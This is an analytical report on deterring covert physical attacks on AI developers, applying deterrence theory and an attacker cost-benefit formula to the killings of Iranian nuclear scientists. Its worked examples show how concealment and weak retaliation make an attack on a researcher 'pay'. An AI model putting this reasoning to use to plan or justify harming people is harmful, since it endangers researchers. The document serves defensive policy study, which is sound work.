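# Deterrence of covert physical attacks on AI researchers and developers

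## What counts as a covert attack, and how deterrence works

Deterrence of covert physical attacks on AI researchers and developers concerns how to keep states, companies, groups and individuals from secretly harming the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It draws on deterrence theory, which strategists developed during the Cold War mostly with nuclear weapons in mind, and on the work of intelligence historians, who have long studied assassinations and other acts that governments carry out and then disown. These fields are relevant to AI because several governments now treat leadership in the technology as a matter of national power, and because a fairly small number of people hold much of the knowledge needed to build the strongest systems.

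No public evidence establishes that any state has covertly killed a researcher at a leading AI company. The public record contains only related cases: the killing of nuclear scientists, above all in Iran; attacks on makers of military drones; an open Iranian threat against American technology companies in 2026; and an attack in the same year on the home of an AI company's chief executive. The lack of a proven case is weaker evidence against such killings than it looks, because a covert attack that goes entirely to plan may leave nothing to find. But the lack of a proven case is also no reason to suppose that hidden cases exist.

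### People, acts and attackers

In this report, an AI researcher or developer is anyone whose work directly advances the most capable AI systems: the scientists who devise the methods, the engineers who build and train the systems, and the people who direct them. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, lists talent, computing power, data, algorithms and energy as the five inputs that set the pace of AI progress, and argues that the United States guards talent far less well than the other four. Frazier mostly has founders and chief executives in mind, which is probably too narrow, because a company may find a new public face more easily than a new engineer who understands why a particular system keeps failing in training.

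Frazier also contrasts AI experts with nuclear scientists. Nuclear scientists typically work for a state, on that state's weapons, while AI experts mostly work for private companies, on products with both commercial and military uses. This difference matters a good deal for deterrence, because an attack on a weapons scientist is plainly an attack on a government, but it is unclear who should respond to an attack on a company's employee.

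A covert attack is deliberate physical harm to a person by a sponsor who intends to stay hidden, or at least be able to deny the act. The harm need not be secret. In an assassination, the death is visible but the sponsor's role is hidden (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018, *Grey is the new black*). Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered an act, with enough confidence to respond. Deniability is the sponsor's ability to disown the act, even when others suspect the truth.

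The definition of a covert attack is wider in some ways than the usual scholarly definition of assassination, and narrower in one. Trenta and Avramov (2026), in *Killing in the Name of the State*, define state-sponsored assassination as the killing or attempted killing, outside a declared war, of a prominent person whom a state has selected in advance for political reasons. A covert attack on an AI developer could injure rather than kill, target an engineer unknown outside the company, or have a sponsor other than a state. A killing that a government promptly announces may well be an assassination, but it is not covert. The term also excludes intelligence collection (secretly obtaining information without trying to damage its source) and sabotage (deliberately damaging a project's equipment, software or facilities).

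States can use their own officers or hire outsiders. In January 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom announced sanctions over an alleged plot in which Iranian intelligence officials worked with drug smugglers and Hells Angels bikers to kill Iranian dissidents. Jessica Davis, in a chapter of Trenta and Avramov's volume, explains that such arrangements are attractive because the state gains skills and deniability, while the criminals gain money and logistical help. A company could have a commercial motive for the same kind of act, and would risk criminal prosecution rather than foreign retaliation. Political groups often want their attacks to be known, because publicity for the cause is much of their purpose. An individual who acts alone has no sponsor to conceal, so the attack is covert only if the attacker tries to hide their own involvement.

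### Four ways of restraining an attacker

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016/17), the political scientist Joseph Nye describes deterrence as making someone believe that an act will do them more harm than good. Cyberattacks are a better guide to deterring covert attacks on AI researchers and developers than nuclear war is, because cyberattacks have many possible culprits, who can hide. The realistic aim is also to reduce cyberattacks, as with ordinary crime, whereas nuclear strategy aims at total prevention.

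In 1959, the American theorist Glenn Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment prevents an act by threatening a penalty that outweighs its gain. Deterrence by denial prevents it by making it unlikely to succeed or achieve its purpose. Snyder had armies and territory in mind, and Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, compares how the two look to an attacker. Nuclear punishment would do enormous damage, but its probability is fairly low because the defender may be unwilling to carry it out. Resistance on the ground is close to certain, though it does less damage. Similarly, a guard at a researcher's door will almost surely respond to an attack, while a government's warning of grave consequences depends on a decision its ministers have not yet made.

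Denial includes resilience, the capacity to recover, as well as guards. Nye counts resilience because it can make an attack look futile in advance. He suggests that Japan might have calculated differently in 1941 had it better understood how the United States would recover from Pearl Harbor. For an AI laboratory, the counterpart is replaceability, meaning how quickly and fully others can take over a lost person's work. Denial also has the great advantage of working without attribution, since a locked door can keep out an intruder whom no one has identified.

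Nye adds two restraints that are more political. The first is entanglement, which exists where an attack would hurt the attacker as well as the victim, even if nobody retaliates. In 2009 the Chinese army urged its government to sell off dollar holdings to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out what the sale would cost China, and the government sided with the bank. AI research has similar ties. According to a Hoover Institution count that Frazier cites, about a quarter of the researchers behind DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had spent time at American academic institutions. Both countries would lose something if scientists became afraid to travel. That loss would probably carry little weight in a serious crisis, and it would carry none with a state as isolated as North Korea, which Nye gives as the standard exception.

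Norms deter because those who break them risk losing standing. In the 1950s the American military treated small nuclear weapons as normal equipment, and their use became nearly taboo only after decades of non-use. The norm against assassination seems to have weakened instead. According to the literature that Trenta and Avramov review, it was already weakening before 2001 and declined during the "war on terror". In one scholar's reading, a new norm that permits "targeted killing" has replaced it. Someone who attacked AI developers would therefore be breaking a rule that several powerful states have already bent, and could cite their actions as precedent.

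Purists would not count entanglement and norms as deterrence. Nye regards this as mainly a semantic question, and Snyder's broader definition supports him. Under that definition, deterrence depends on "the total cost-gain expectations of the party to be deterred", and conscience can affect those expectations, as can the threat of force.

### What a threat of punishment needs

A government that issues a threat has to make clear which acts it forbids. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* criticises the phrase "malign influence" as too vague, and recommends that governments define the acts they want to prevent much more precisely. A warning against "hostile acts toward our AI industry" would also be too vague, because it might cover hiring away an employee, stealing a design or killing a researcher. The September 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi was more specific. It ruled out state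 support for the cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage, which at least gave others a baseline for judging China's conduct.

A large state usually has the capability to retaliate, with options ranging from diplomatic protest and economic sanctions to force. An AI company can hire guards and lawyers but cannot sanction a foreign intelligence service, so it must rely on its government to make the threat. Deterrence then depends on credibility, which is how far the party being deterred believes the threat would be carried out. Cold War strategists faced this problem when defending allies. Europeans asked whether an American president would really risk New York to defend Berlin, and the presence of American soldiers helped make that promise credible because they would die in any attack. A government that promises to avenge a private citizen faces the same doubt on a smaller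 scale, since an attacker may question whether it would risk a war, or even a trade agreement, over one software engineer.

Attribution is the biggest problem that covert attacks pose for deterrence theory. Nye treats it as a matter of degree, with three audiences. The defending government wants high confidence before it acts, partly because it fears that a third party is trying to provoke a fight. The attacker knows what it did but can never be sure how much the other side has found out. The public at home and abroad may want proof that the government would rather not give, since publishing evidence can expose its source. Attribution can also take time. Many people blamed Russia for a theft of data from the bank JPMorgan Chase in 2014, but the American Justice Department identified a criminal gang as the culprit late in 2015.

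*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) builds a mathematical model around three kinds of mistake. A defender can see an attack where there was none, miss one that occurred, or blame the wrong party. All three can happen after a suspicious death. Some assassinations resemble deaths from natural causes, as Glenn Cross and Richard Beedham note in Trenta and Avramov's volume, so the victim's government may not know there is anything to avenge. A government can just as easily mistake a scientist's fatal heart attack for an assassination.

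In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, which receives an imperfect signal of who attacked and incurs a loss if it punishes an innocent party. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less, which makes it safer for the others to attack too. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence exploited suspicion of another country in this way when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Watching only one or two chief adversaries can therefore make it easier for everyone else to avoid blame.

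Baliga and colleagues also show that better attribution does not always improve deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps, as does detecting more attacks, provided that this does not make the culprit harder to identify. But seeking too much certainty can backfire, because a defender with finer evidence may learn that its case is weak and hold back where it would previously have retaliated. If the defender can commit in advance, it should respond more harshly to some kinds of evidence, and perhaps more gently where the evidence is especially ambiguous.

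Assurance is the requirement for deterrence that people most often overlook. It is a stated or implied promise not to carry out the threatened punishment if the other side refrains from the act. Without that promise, the other side has no reason to refrain. Early in the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt declared that the United States would not use chemical weapons unless its enemies used them first, which was both an assurance and a veiled threat.

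Even when a threat meets all these conditions, it is hard to show that it worked, because success means that something didn't happen. Late in 2016 the Obama administration warned Russia over its interference in the American election. Russian hacking seemed to slow, and the administration credited deterrence, but critics replied that the Russians had already got most of what they wanted. Nye observes that judging such claims requires carefully reconstructing what would have happened without the threat, and Hudson Institute's *The Decline of Deterrence* likewise concedes that nobody can prove such strategies have worked. The absence of any established state killing of an AI developer is similarly ambiguous. Potential attackers may fear punishment, but they may also see little to gain, prefer to steal the work, or never have considered an attack.

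### When an attack pays

A simple rule brings these considerations together. For an attacker who weighs costs and benefits, an attack pays if

s × B − K − a × r × C > 0

where s is the chance of success, B the benefit of success, K the cost of mounting the attack, a the chance of attribution, r the chance of retaliation once the victim's side has attributed the attack, and C the cost of that retaliation to the attacker. B, K and C all need to be on one scale, and what counts is the attacker's own estimate of each quantity, however mistaken.

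As an invented example, let s = 0.5, B = 100, K = 5, a = 0.6, r = 0.5 and C = 200. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 100 = 50 and the expected punishment is 0.6 × 0.5 × 200 = 60, so the attack is worth 50 − 5 − 60 = −15 and a calculating attacker would not attack. If the attacker finds a better way to hide and a drops to 0.2, the expected punishment falls to 20 and the attack is worth 50 − 5 − 20 = +25, even though the threatened punishment is the same. The break-even point is a = 0.45, so with these numbers a defender could deter the attack while failing to solve more than half of such cases.

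A forerunner of this rule is a formula by the political scientist Alexander George, which Yamashita reproduces. Under it, deterrence tends to hold when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C is the aggressor's cost, R is the damage the aggressor expects to suffer and B is the aggressor's benefit. In this formula, the aggressor benefits only if there is no retaliation. That makes sense for an invasion, which a counter-attack can reverse, but retaliation cannot bring back a scientist who has been killed, so the rule above treats success and punishment separately.

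The rule can accommodate all four restraints. Guards and other protection lower s and raise K. Threats of punishment work through r and C. Entanglement is best treated as a deduction from B, because a successful attack also harms the attacker, whoever gets the blame. Norms would require adding a loss that depends on a but not on r, because a government can lose its reputation even if no one retaliates.

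Deterrence also depends on assurance, though less obviously. The rule compares attacking with doing nothing, which it assigns a value of zero. Suppose a state believes it has a 0.2 chance of being punished even if it does nothing, because its rival is hostile or bad at identifying culprits. Doing nothing then has an expected value of −0.2 × 200 = −40. With the first set of numbers, attacking is still worth −15, so the state now does better to attack. The loss of assurance weakens deterrence exactly as much as the fall in attribution did.

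Replaceability lowers B. If colleagues can take over the victim's work within weeks, the attacker gains only a short delay in return for a serious risk. If B falls from 100 to 40 when a is only 0.2, the attack is worth 20 − 5 − 20 = −5, so the attacker expects to lose by it, even though they will probably never face the consequences. Frazier believes that leading AI experts have few substitutes, and points to the sums companies pay for them, including reported signing bonuses of $100 million. These sums suggest that experts are hard to replace, but they are weak evidence of how long a whole country's research would suffer from one person's death, because a company may pay that much to be a few months ahead of its competitors. Frazier also estimates that about 200 researchers led DeepSeek's advance, which is a small group by most standards but still a large number of people to assassinate.

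Replaceability reduces B only if the attacker wants to slow the work. In another chapter of Trenta and Avramov's volume, Kiril Avramov and three co-authors study ninety-nine alleged Russian state killings since the Soviet collapse and argue that the motive was primarily retaliation against the victim. An attacker who wants revenge gains just as much if a capable deputy can take over the victim's work. Much the same is true of an attacker who wants to frighten other researchers out of the field.

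The rule also assumes that attackers calculate, and calculate well. The Hudson Institute acknowledges that research in the cognitive and behavioural sciences has overturned some older assumptions about how rationally people choose under risk. Most European leaders in 1914 expected a short war with limited losses, but the war brought down three emperors. A state also isn't a single decision-maker. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may differ widely on what risk is acceptable, so a warning that worries the diplomats may not worry the people who plan operations.

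Domestic politics can turn a drawback of an attack into an advantage, or the reverse. President Kennedy was astounded when his approval rating rose to 82 per cent after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, because the fiasco made him look active. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, goes further, arguing that covert action serves the stories about security threats that matter to the audiences that keep a leader in power. On that view, a leader may order an attack that its likely effect on a foreign AI programme would not justify.

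Finally, some attackers welcome punishment. For someone who seeks martyrdom or a public trial, C is negative, and better attribution makes the attack more attractive. Nye accepts that truly suicidal actors are always difficult to deter. NSI (2024) reviews four models that came from terrorism scholars' efforts to adapt deterrence theory to such attackers. One of them, deterrence by delegitimization, targets the beliefs a group uses to justify its violence. Denial still works on these attackers if they care whether the attack succeeds.

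### Why states hide what others can guess

States keep trying to make operations deniable even when everyone suspects them, so deniability must do more than lower a. In 1948 the American government defined covert operations as ones whose official sponsorship is not evident to outsiders and which it can plausibly disclaim if they are uncovered. Cormac and Aldrich find that many famous operations never met this standard. Newspapers described the preparations for the Bay of Pigs before it happened, and President Nasser of Egypt sent a Christmas card to the men running Britain's secret war against his interests in Yemen. British officials described such operations more honestly. By the mid-1960s they distinguished "untraceable" operations, in which nobody could prove Britain's involvement and ideally nobody would suspect it, from merely "deniable" ones, in which there might be decent evidence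 but ministers judged that they could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations.

Such acts are apparent but not acknowledged, and attackers seem to commit them this way mainly because they fear escalation, a move by either side to a more severe or wider form of conflict. Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* argues, according to a review from ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, that leaders hide interventions so that hawkish publics will not push them to escalate. This explains why the victim often goes along with the pretence. A government that publicly accuses another of murder has to respond, and may prefer not to. When dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria in February 2018, non-acknowledgement helped Russia and the United States let the matter drop.

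Deniability lowers r as well as a. If nearly everyone in the invented example believes the sponsor guilty (a = 0.9), but the chance of retaliation without an admission is only 0.1 (r = 0.1), the expected punishment is 0.9 × 0.1 × 200 = 18. The attack is then worth +27, slightly more than when the sponsor was well hidden. A 2025 essay in E-International Relations argues that independent investigators using public data have made many Russian denials implausible, but that Russia has still found new room to operate below the threshold of armed conflict with NATO. Better detective work alone may therefore protect AI developers less than some people hope.

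A covert attack can also send a message if people suspect who was behind it. Israel did not admit its 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor, but the strike could warn Iran only if the denials were hard to believe. Carson and Yarhi-Milo theorize in *Covert Communication* that covert action shows resolve because it uses up resources, risks a wider conflict and exposes leaders to trouble at home. Hänni, in *Intelligence and strategic communication*, agrees that intelligence services sometimes send strategic messages this way. By the same reasoning, a sponsor could kill one researcher to warn others that they are within reach, provided they can guess who was responsible, even if no court can establish it.

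Such messages may not arrive reliably. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, objects that covert action costs and risks less than open action, so an observer might just as well read it as a sign of weakness. She also asks how the audience is supposed to recognize a signal, given all the other reasons states have for secrecy. British special forces raids against Indonesia in the 1960s failed partly because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor that the message did not get through. If Avramov and his co-authors are right that Russian killings are mostly retaliation, observers have been reading messages into acts that had little to do with messaging.

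Ambiguity can also hurt the sponsor. Cormac and Aldrich warn that open secrets start rumours that nobody can control, which can raise tension and the general risk of conflict over time. During the insurgency in Iraq, for example, many people believed that the CIA was flying in suicide bombers. A government with a reputation for unacknowledged killing will attract blame for deaths it did not cause, including the natural death of a scientist at an awkward moment, and may then face part of the cost C whether or not it attacks.

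## The killing of nuclear scientists, above all in Iran

Nuclear weapons programmes provide the longest public record of states attacking people for their technical knowledge. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops* (2025), the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark report nearly 100 instances of "scientist targeting" between 1944 and 2025, in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. This category is much broader than covert attack, because it includes threats that were never carried out and killings that the attacker openly claimed.

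At least four countries have targeted scientists from nine national nuclear programmes in this way. The United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, while Britain and the Soviet Union were responsible for others. Since 1950 the most frequent targets have worked for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. In an earlier talk at the University of Notre Dame, reported in NDISC's *Targeting the Talent*, Whitlark counted 48 killings and said that was not many if the strategy works but a lot if it doesn't. Jordan's CV still listed the full study as work in progress in February 2026, so other scholars have had little chance to examine how Jordan and Whitlark classified doubtful cases.

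Doreen Horschig has built a second dataset, which covers attacks on nuclear programmes in general. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* counts seventy operations from 1940 to 2023, including air strikes, sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations. Fifteen of them took place in the early 2020s, more than in the whole of the 1980s. Part of that rise may reflect better reporting, since journalists would probably notice a suspicious death more readily in 2022 than in 1962. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* (2024) found that assassination was the most common type of attack. But most states have never used any of these methods, and the total is much lower without the attacks attributed to Israel.

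The earliest case shows how badly an attacker can misjudge a scientist's importance. *Overview* (Tobey 2020, first published in 2012) describes a 1942 proposal by two physicists on the Allied side to kidnap Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Nazi Germany. By December 1944, Moe Berg, who worked for American intelligence, had orders to attend a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich and kill him if he gave any sign that Germany was close to a bomb. Heisenberg gave none, and Berg let him live. The Allies later learned that Germany was nowhere near a bomb (Rehman 2025, *The Battle for Brilliant Minds*). Tobey suspects that Manhattan Project scientists overestimated Heisenberg's role partly because several of them had studied with him.

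Later cases were smaller and more obscure. In 1962, according to a history that Tobey cites, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, killed a German businessman who bought parts for Egypt's missile programme, and tried to kill an electronics expert. The head of Iraq's nuclear programme, Yahia El-Meshad, died of a beating in a Paris hotel in 1980, and the police never identified his killer. That year Mossad allegedly bombed an Italian engineer's home and firm to warn Europeans who were helping Iraq. The historian Wellerstein (2012) still described the killing of scientists as a fairly novel kind of non-proliferation policy while the attacks in Iran were under way. Those attacks stood out because they came one after another and struck a single programme.

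### What happened in Iran, and who admitted it

The first death in the Iranian series may not belong in it. Ardeshir Hosseinpour, who worked at a uranium conversion plant in Isfahan, died in January 2007, reportedly of gas poisoning. Tobey says it may have been an industrial accident. An American private intelligence company blamed Mossad, but Hosseinpour's sister said in 2014 that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had killed him for refusing to work on weapons.

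The next four deaths were plainly murders. A bomb killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in January 2010. On one day that November, bombs killed the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who taught at the same university. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan in January 2012.

Iran variously blamed Israel, the United States and Britain. According to Tobey, all three denied involvement, but in other accounts, Israel neither confirmed nor denied it. Western intelligence sources have reportedly confirmed an Israeli role, and most later writers assume one. Iran's prosecutions are less reliable evidence. In 2012 Iran executed a man who had confessed on television to killing Ali-Mohammadi for Mossad, and Western officials reportedly thought the confession was genuine. But another man Iranian media had presented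 as one of the killers was later exonerated and said interrogators had tortured him into confessing.

No comparable killing followed for almost nine years. Israel reportedly ended the campaign in 2013 under pressure from the United States, which was trying to negotiate limits on Iran's nuclear work. The negotiations led to an agreement in 2015, and President Trump withdrew from it in 2018. In November 2020 attackers shot dead Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western and Israeli intelligence regarded as the architect of Iran's nuclear weapons effort. Israel did not claim responsibility, but Rehman has little doubt that it was involved.

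In 2022 four more Iranian officials died in circumstances Horschig calls unresolved but suspicious. Two were scientists at a military research centre who fell ill and died in the same month. Such cases make the number of victims uncertain. Jordan and Whitlark count ten scientists killed between 2007 and June 2025, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six. The four deaths in 2022 could explain the difference.

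On 13 June 2025 Israel killed a group of senior Iranian scientists while its aircraft attacked Iran's nuclear sites, air defences and energy infrastructure. It claimed the killings immediately, having previously hidden its role. Jordan and Whitlark count at least 14 scientists killed. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that studies nuclear programmes, later identified 19 dead in the twelve days of war that followed. Eleven were on a list that the Israeli military published. The names of the other eight came from Iranian media, and the institute found no evidence linking them to the weapons programme. One of the eight was the wife of a man on the Israeli list, and many other relatives also died.

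The killings of 2025 were therefore open acts of war, even though Israel had planned them in secret. This section includes them because their victims and purpose were much the same as those of the earlier killings. Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the 2010 bombing, was among the dead.

### Why Iran did not deter the killings

Iran's leaders lacked a threat of punishment that Israel both believed and feared. Attribution was a smaller problem, because they were confident from early on that they knew who was responsible for the killings, and they said so in public.

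Iran's early signals were weak. In 2011, its envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, called the killings a crime against humanity but added that Iran "is not going to retaliate". Tobey reads this as both a claim of restraint and a reminder that Iran could take revenge. Either way, a promise not to retaliate does little to discourage the next attack. Iran may have had little choice, since it could hardly match Israel in open conflict, and because the killings were deniable, the decision to start one fell to Iran.

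Iran sometimes retaliated against Israel, but seldom in a way that linked the retaliation to a scientist's death. In March 2022 it fired ballistic missiles at what Horschig describes as Israeli targets in Iraq, in response to a secret Israeli air strike on a drone factory. This may suggest that Iran was more willing to retaliate openly for attacks on its factories than for the killing of its scientists. In June 2025 it fired missiles at Israel itself, but by then the scientists were dead and the two countries were at war over much more than the killings.

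Israeli scientists came under threat later in 2025, when a website offered money for attacks on Israeli academics, from $1,000 for intimidation to $100,000 for killing any of 40 "special targets". HSToday's *Iran-Linked Website Posts Assassination Bounties on Israeli Academics* reports that Israeli officials suspected the Iranian state. Ben Am and Fixler (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, attribute the campaign to Iran and argue that media coverage had already achieved the campaign's goal of scaring Israelis, although the site was no longer active. The threat was flawed as deterrence because a government that disowns a threat cannot easily promise to withdraw it, so Israel had no assurance that sparing Iranian scientists would make its own any safer.

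For years Iran's strongest deterrent was probably its allies. Israeli planners had to expect that Hezbollah in Lebanon and Hamas in Gaza would retaliate on Iran's behalf if a conflict broke out. Jordan and Whitlark describe how that threat faded before June 2025. Israel had badly damaged both groups, and Iran had lost another long-standing ally when the Assad regime fell in Syria. Israel had also destroyed air defences around Tehran and near important nuclear sites. In the rule given earlier, the loss of allies sharply lowered C, the cost of retaliation to the attacker, and the loss of air defences raised s, the chance that an attack would succeed. Israel claimed the killings and bombed Iran at the same time, which made attribution certain and some retaliation almost certain, so only the size of C could still have deterred it.

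The attacker's view of the stakes mattered at least as much. Tobey argues that when a government believes a hostile nuclear weapon could destroy it, ordinary doubts about the quality of its intelligence or the consequences of an attack may seem irrelevant. In the invented example used earlier, if B, the benefit of success, rises from 100 to 1,000 while the chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. After subtracting the cost of 5 and the expected punishment of 60, the attack is still worth +35. To deter it, the defender would have to raise C from 200 to more than 316, which a weakened state may be unable to do. Horschig likewise reports that states accept substantial risks to attack another country's nuclear programme when they see it as a grave threat, and that the prospect of military retaliation does not deter them.

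The attacker may also have wanted confrontation. Carnegie Endowment (2020) doubts that whoever killed Fakhrizadeh mainly wanted to slow the nuclear programme. It argues that they preferred a conflict that might hasten the end of the Iranian government to an agreement that would leave it in place. If so, Iranian retaliation would have helped them, and a stronger threat of it would have made the killing more attractive. No public evidence confirms this inference about motives, but it would help to explain why Iran held back after the killing, when a new American president who might revive the nuclear agreement was about to take office.

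Other governments added little to the punishment an attacker could expect. Horschig judges that states that covertly attacked nuclear programmes have faced no significant international repercussions, and that the usual response has been verbal condemnation. Horschig also finds that other states tend to say nothing if the target stays silent. A government that hides an attack to avoid looking weak therefore gives up some of the little outside support it could have had.

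The United States, Israel's closest ally, has the best claim to have restrained the killings. If the reports about 2013 are right, they paused because Washington wanted an agreement with Iran and Israel did not want to defy its ally. That looks more like what Nye calls entanglement than a response to Iranian threats. The evidence is thin, however, since a campaign can also pause because its organisers have run out of accessible targets or lost agents to arrest.

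### Did the killings slow the programme?

The best argument that such killings work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by experience and cannot fully write down. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* gives the example of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An engineer can learn what to build from a diagram, but can learn why the machines keep failing only through long practice. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons design relies so heavily on such knowledge that the world could in principle "uninvent" the bomb if one generation of designers stopped passing its skills to the next.

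The eleven scientists on the Israeli list had plenty of this knowledge. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, their average age was 60, and at least nine had worked on the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons project of the early 2000s. All eleven had ties to its successor organisation, six as senior managers. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at many points at once, and four in neutron initiators, which start the chain reaction. The institute thinks only a few people in such a secretive programme probably knew how all the parts fitted together. It also reports that Israel destroyed a copy of the programme's archive, so successors may have fewer documents to learn from.

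Iranian officials partly agreed. One said that "hundreds of nuclear scientists" could replace the dead, but an official would say this whether or not it was true. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the dead scientists had worked, admitted that the losses had left a gap that would take time to fill, though he insisted that Iran could fill it. Al Majalla estimates the delay at years, but concludes that Israel has not stopped Iran from passing nuclear expertise from one generation to the next, because Iran still has surviving experts, university departments and possible help from Russia.

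The killings before 2025 were less effective. Even the institute, which considers the latest killings a severe blow, judges that Iran could manage the earlier losses in the long run. Tobey points out that a nuclear weapons programme involves hundreds of key people, and that a country with enough scientists to attempt a bomb can usually survive the loss of several. He thinks the American army could very likely have replaced even General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Attackers also need to know whose skills the programme will require next, which is harder than knowing who mattered in the past. At some stages, a technician who operates machinery may be more important than a famous physicist.

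Iran had also prepared for the loss of staff, or at least for disruption to their work. In 2003, when its leaders decided to shrink and conceal the Amad Plan, a technical committee met for eight days to discuss how to preserve it. According to the minutes, which Israel later took from an Iranian archive, Ali-Mohammadi urged his colleagues to document all their work and keep their best staff. Tehranchi, another physicist, insisted that the number of personnel would not fall. Shahriari and Abbasi-Davani also spoke at the meetings. Attacks killed Ali-Mohammadi and Shahriari in 2010, and Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani in 2025. Yet in 2025 Israel still considered the programme dangerous enough to justify a war, which suggests that the earlier killings had achieved much less than it wanted.

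Iran's universities could help it recover. Ten of the eleven scientists on the Israeli list held academic posts, and several had supervised many students. Their deaths removed the people best placed to train successors, but many of those successors had probably already finished their training. Abbasi-Davani said in April 2025 that nuclear knowledge was spread throughout Iran's teaching and research institutions. He had good reason to exaggerate, but spreading knowledge this way is a form of deterrence by denial.

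Killings may also discourage people from joining a programme. *Fear rises among Iranian physicists* (Dacey, 2010) described academics in Iran as living in critical fear after the double attack of November 2010. In 2025 Israel deliberately spread such fear by warning a much larger group of scientists through social media that work on nuclear weapons would get them killed. The Israeli diplomat Joshua Zarka predicted, in a report carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, that anyone asked to join a future weapons programme would "think twice". In the same report the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig asked whether physics students would be next. Zarka's prediction is plausible, but neither it nor the accounts of fear show how many people refused to join. Physicists in Iran may also have reason to fear the consequences of refusing the government.

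Some of the evidence that the killings hardened the programme is also anecdotal, but Abbasi-Davani's case illustrates the effect well. A year after the attempt on his life, he was head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organisation. In a 2011 speech to the IAEA, he complained that international sanctions documents listed the names and addresses of Iranian scientists, and demanded that the agency "clear its name" over the killings. He later said on television that Iran could make nuclear weapons and that he would work on them if asked. Tobey expected such experiences to harden Iran's position in negotiations. Jordan and Whitlark add that a government that honours dead scientists as martyrs may win public support for expanding the work that made them targets.

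A more definite drawback of the killings is greater secrecy. Staff who believe that a leak could get them killed will guard information more closely, and a government can cite their safety as a reason to keep inspectors from meeting them. The attacker and the diplomats who might limit the programme by agreement then know less about it. After the 2025 killings, Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to secure housing and replaced those who had been teaching. These measures protect the scientists but also remove them from open academic life, where foreigners could once see some of their work.

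This evidence suggests that killings can delay a determined state but seldom stop it. Horschig reaches a similar conclusion from the academic literature, which credits assassination with modest success at best. It is much harder to say how much delay the killings in Iran caused, and with what drawbacks, because their effects can't be separated from those of other measures against the nuclear program. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, destroyed roughly 1,000 centrifuges in the same period as the early killings. Sanctions restricted Iran's purchases, and the 2015 agreement limited its nuclear activities. In 2025, bombs hit laboratories and enrichment plants as well as scientists.

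Evidence that the programme grew is equally hard to interpret. By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to about 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade, and opponents of the killings could cite this as proof that they failed or backfired. But many of the victims worked on turning uranium into a weapon, a separate task from enriching it. Iran also expanded enrichment after the United States reimposed sanctions in 2018, so there is at least one other explanation for the growth. The Carnegie Endowment argues that anyone who believes a killing was meant to prevent a bomb must assume that Iran had decided to build one. If it had not, the killings could not have delayed a bomb's completion.

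Counting the scientists' publications would not settle the question either. Weapons programmes do not publish their most important results, and a physicist's publication record will look much the same after a move into secret work as after giving up physics. Even with a complete version of Jordan and Whitlark's dataset, comparing countries could not easily isolate the effect of killing scientists, because states attack the programmes they fear most, and those programmes usually face sanctions and sabotage as well.

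### How far AI experts resemble nuclear scientists

At least one AI researcher, Majid Tajan Jari, died in the June 2025 war. Iranian media described him as a pioneer of the field, and he was fatally injured when a building opposite his home exploded. The Institute for Science and International Security knows of no role he played in the weapons programme, and nothing shows that Israel meant to kill him. An Iranian government letter lists a second AI specialist among the dead, but reports conflict about who he was. These deaths are not evidence that any state has begun to target AI experts.

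Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, nevertheless thinks that this could happen. He expects the states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work) to see the contest as increasingly existential. Governments might then start to see leading developers as legitimate targets, as some have seen nuclear scientists. If a government believed that a rival's AI would leave it helpless, its estimate of B could rise as high as Israel's did over Iran, and the same calculation would favour an attack even if it were unlikely to succeed.

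Frazier's contrast between state weapons scientists and private AI staff suggests that a government might respond less firmly to an attack on a company's employee. But Iran's scientists worked for the state, and it still failed to protect them. Deterrence also depends on the power of the victim's country, and the United States and China could each do an attacker far more damage than Iran could. Suppose the chance of attribution stays at 0.6, while r, the chance of retaliation, falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because the victim is a private citizen, and C rises from 200 to 1,000 because the victim's country is a great power. The expected punishment is then 0.6 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 120, up from 60. A lower chance of retaliation therefore need not make AI staff easier targets than nuclear scientists, provided the attacker takes that chance seriously.

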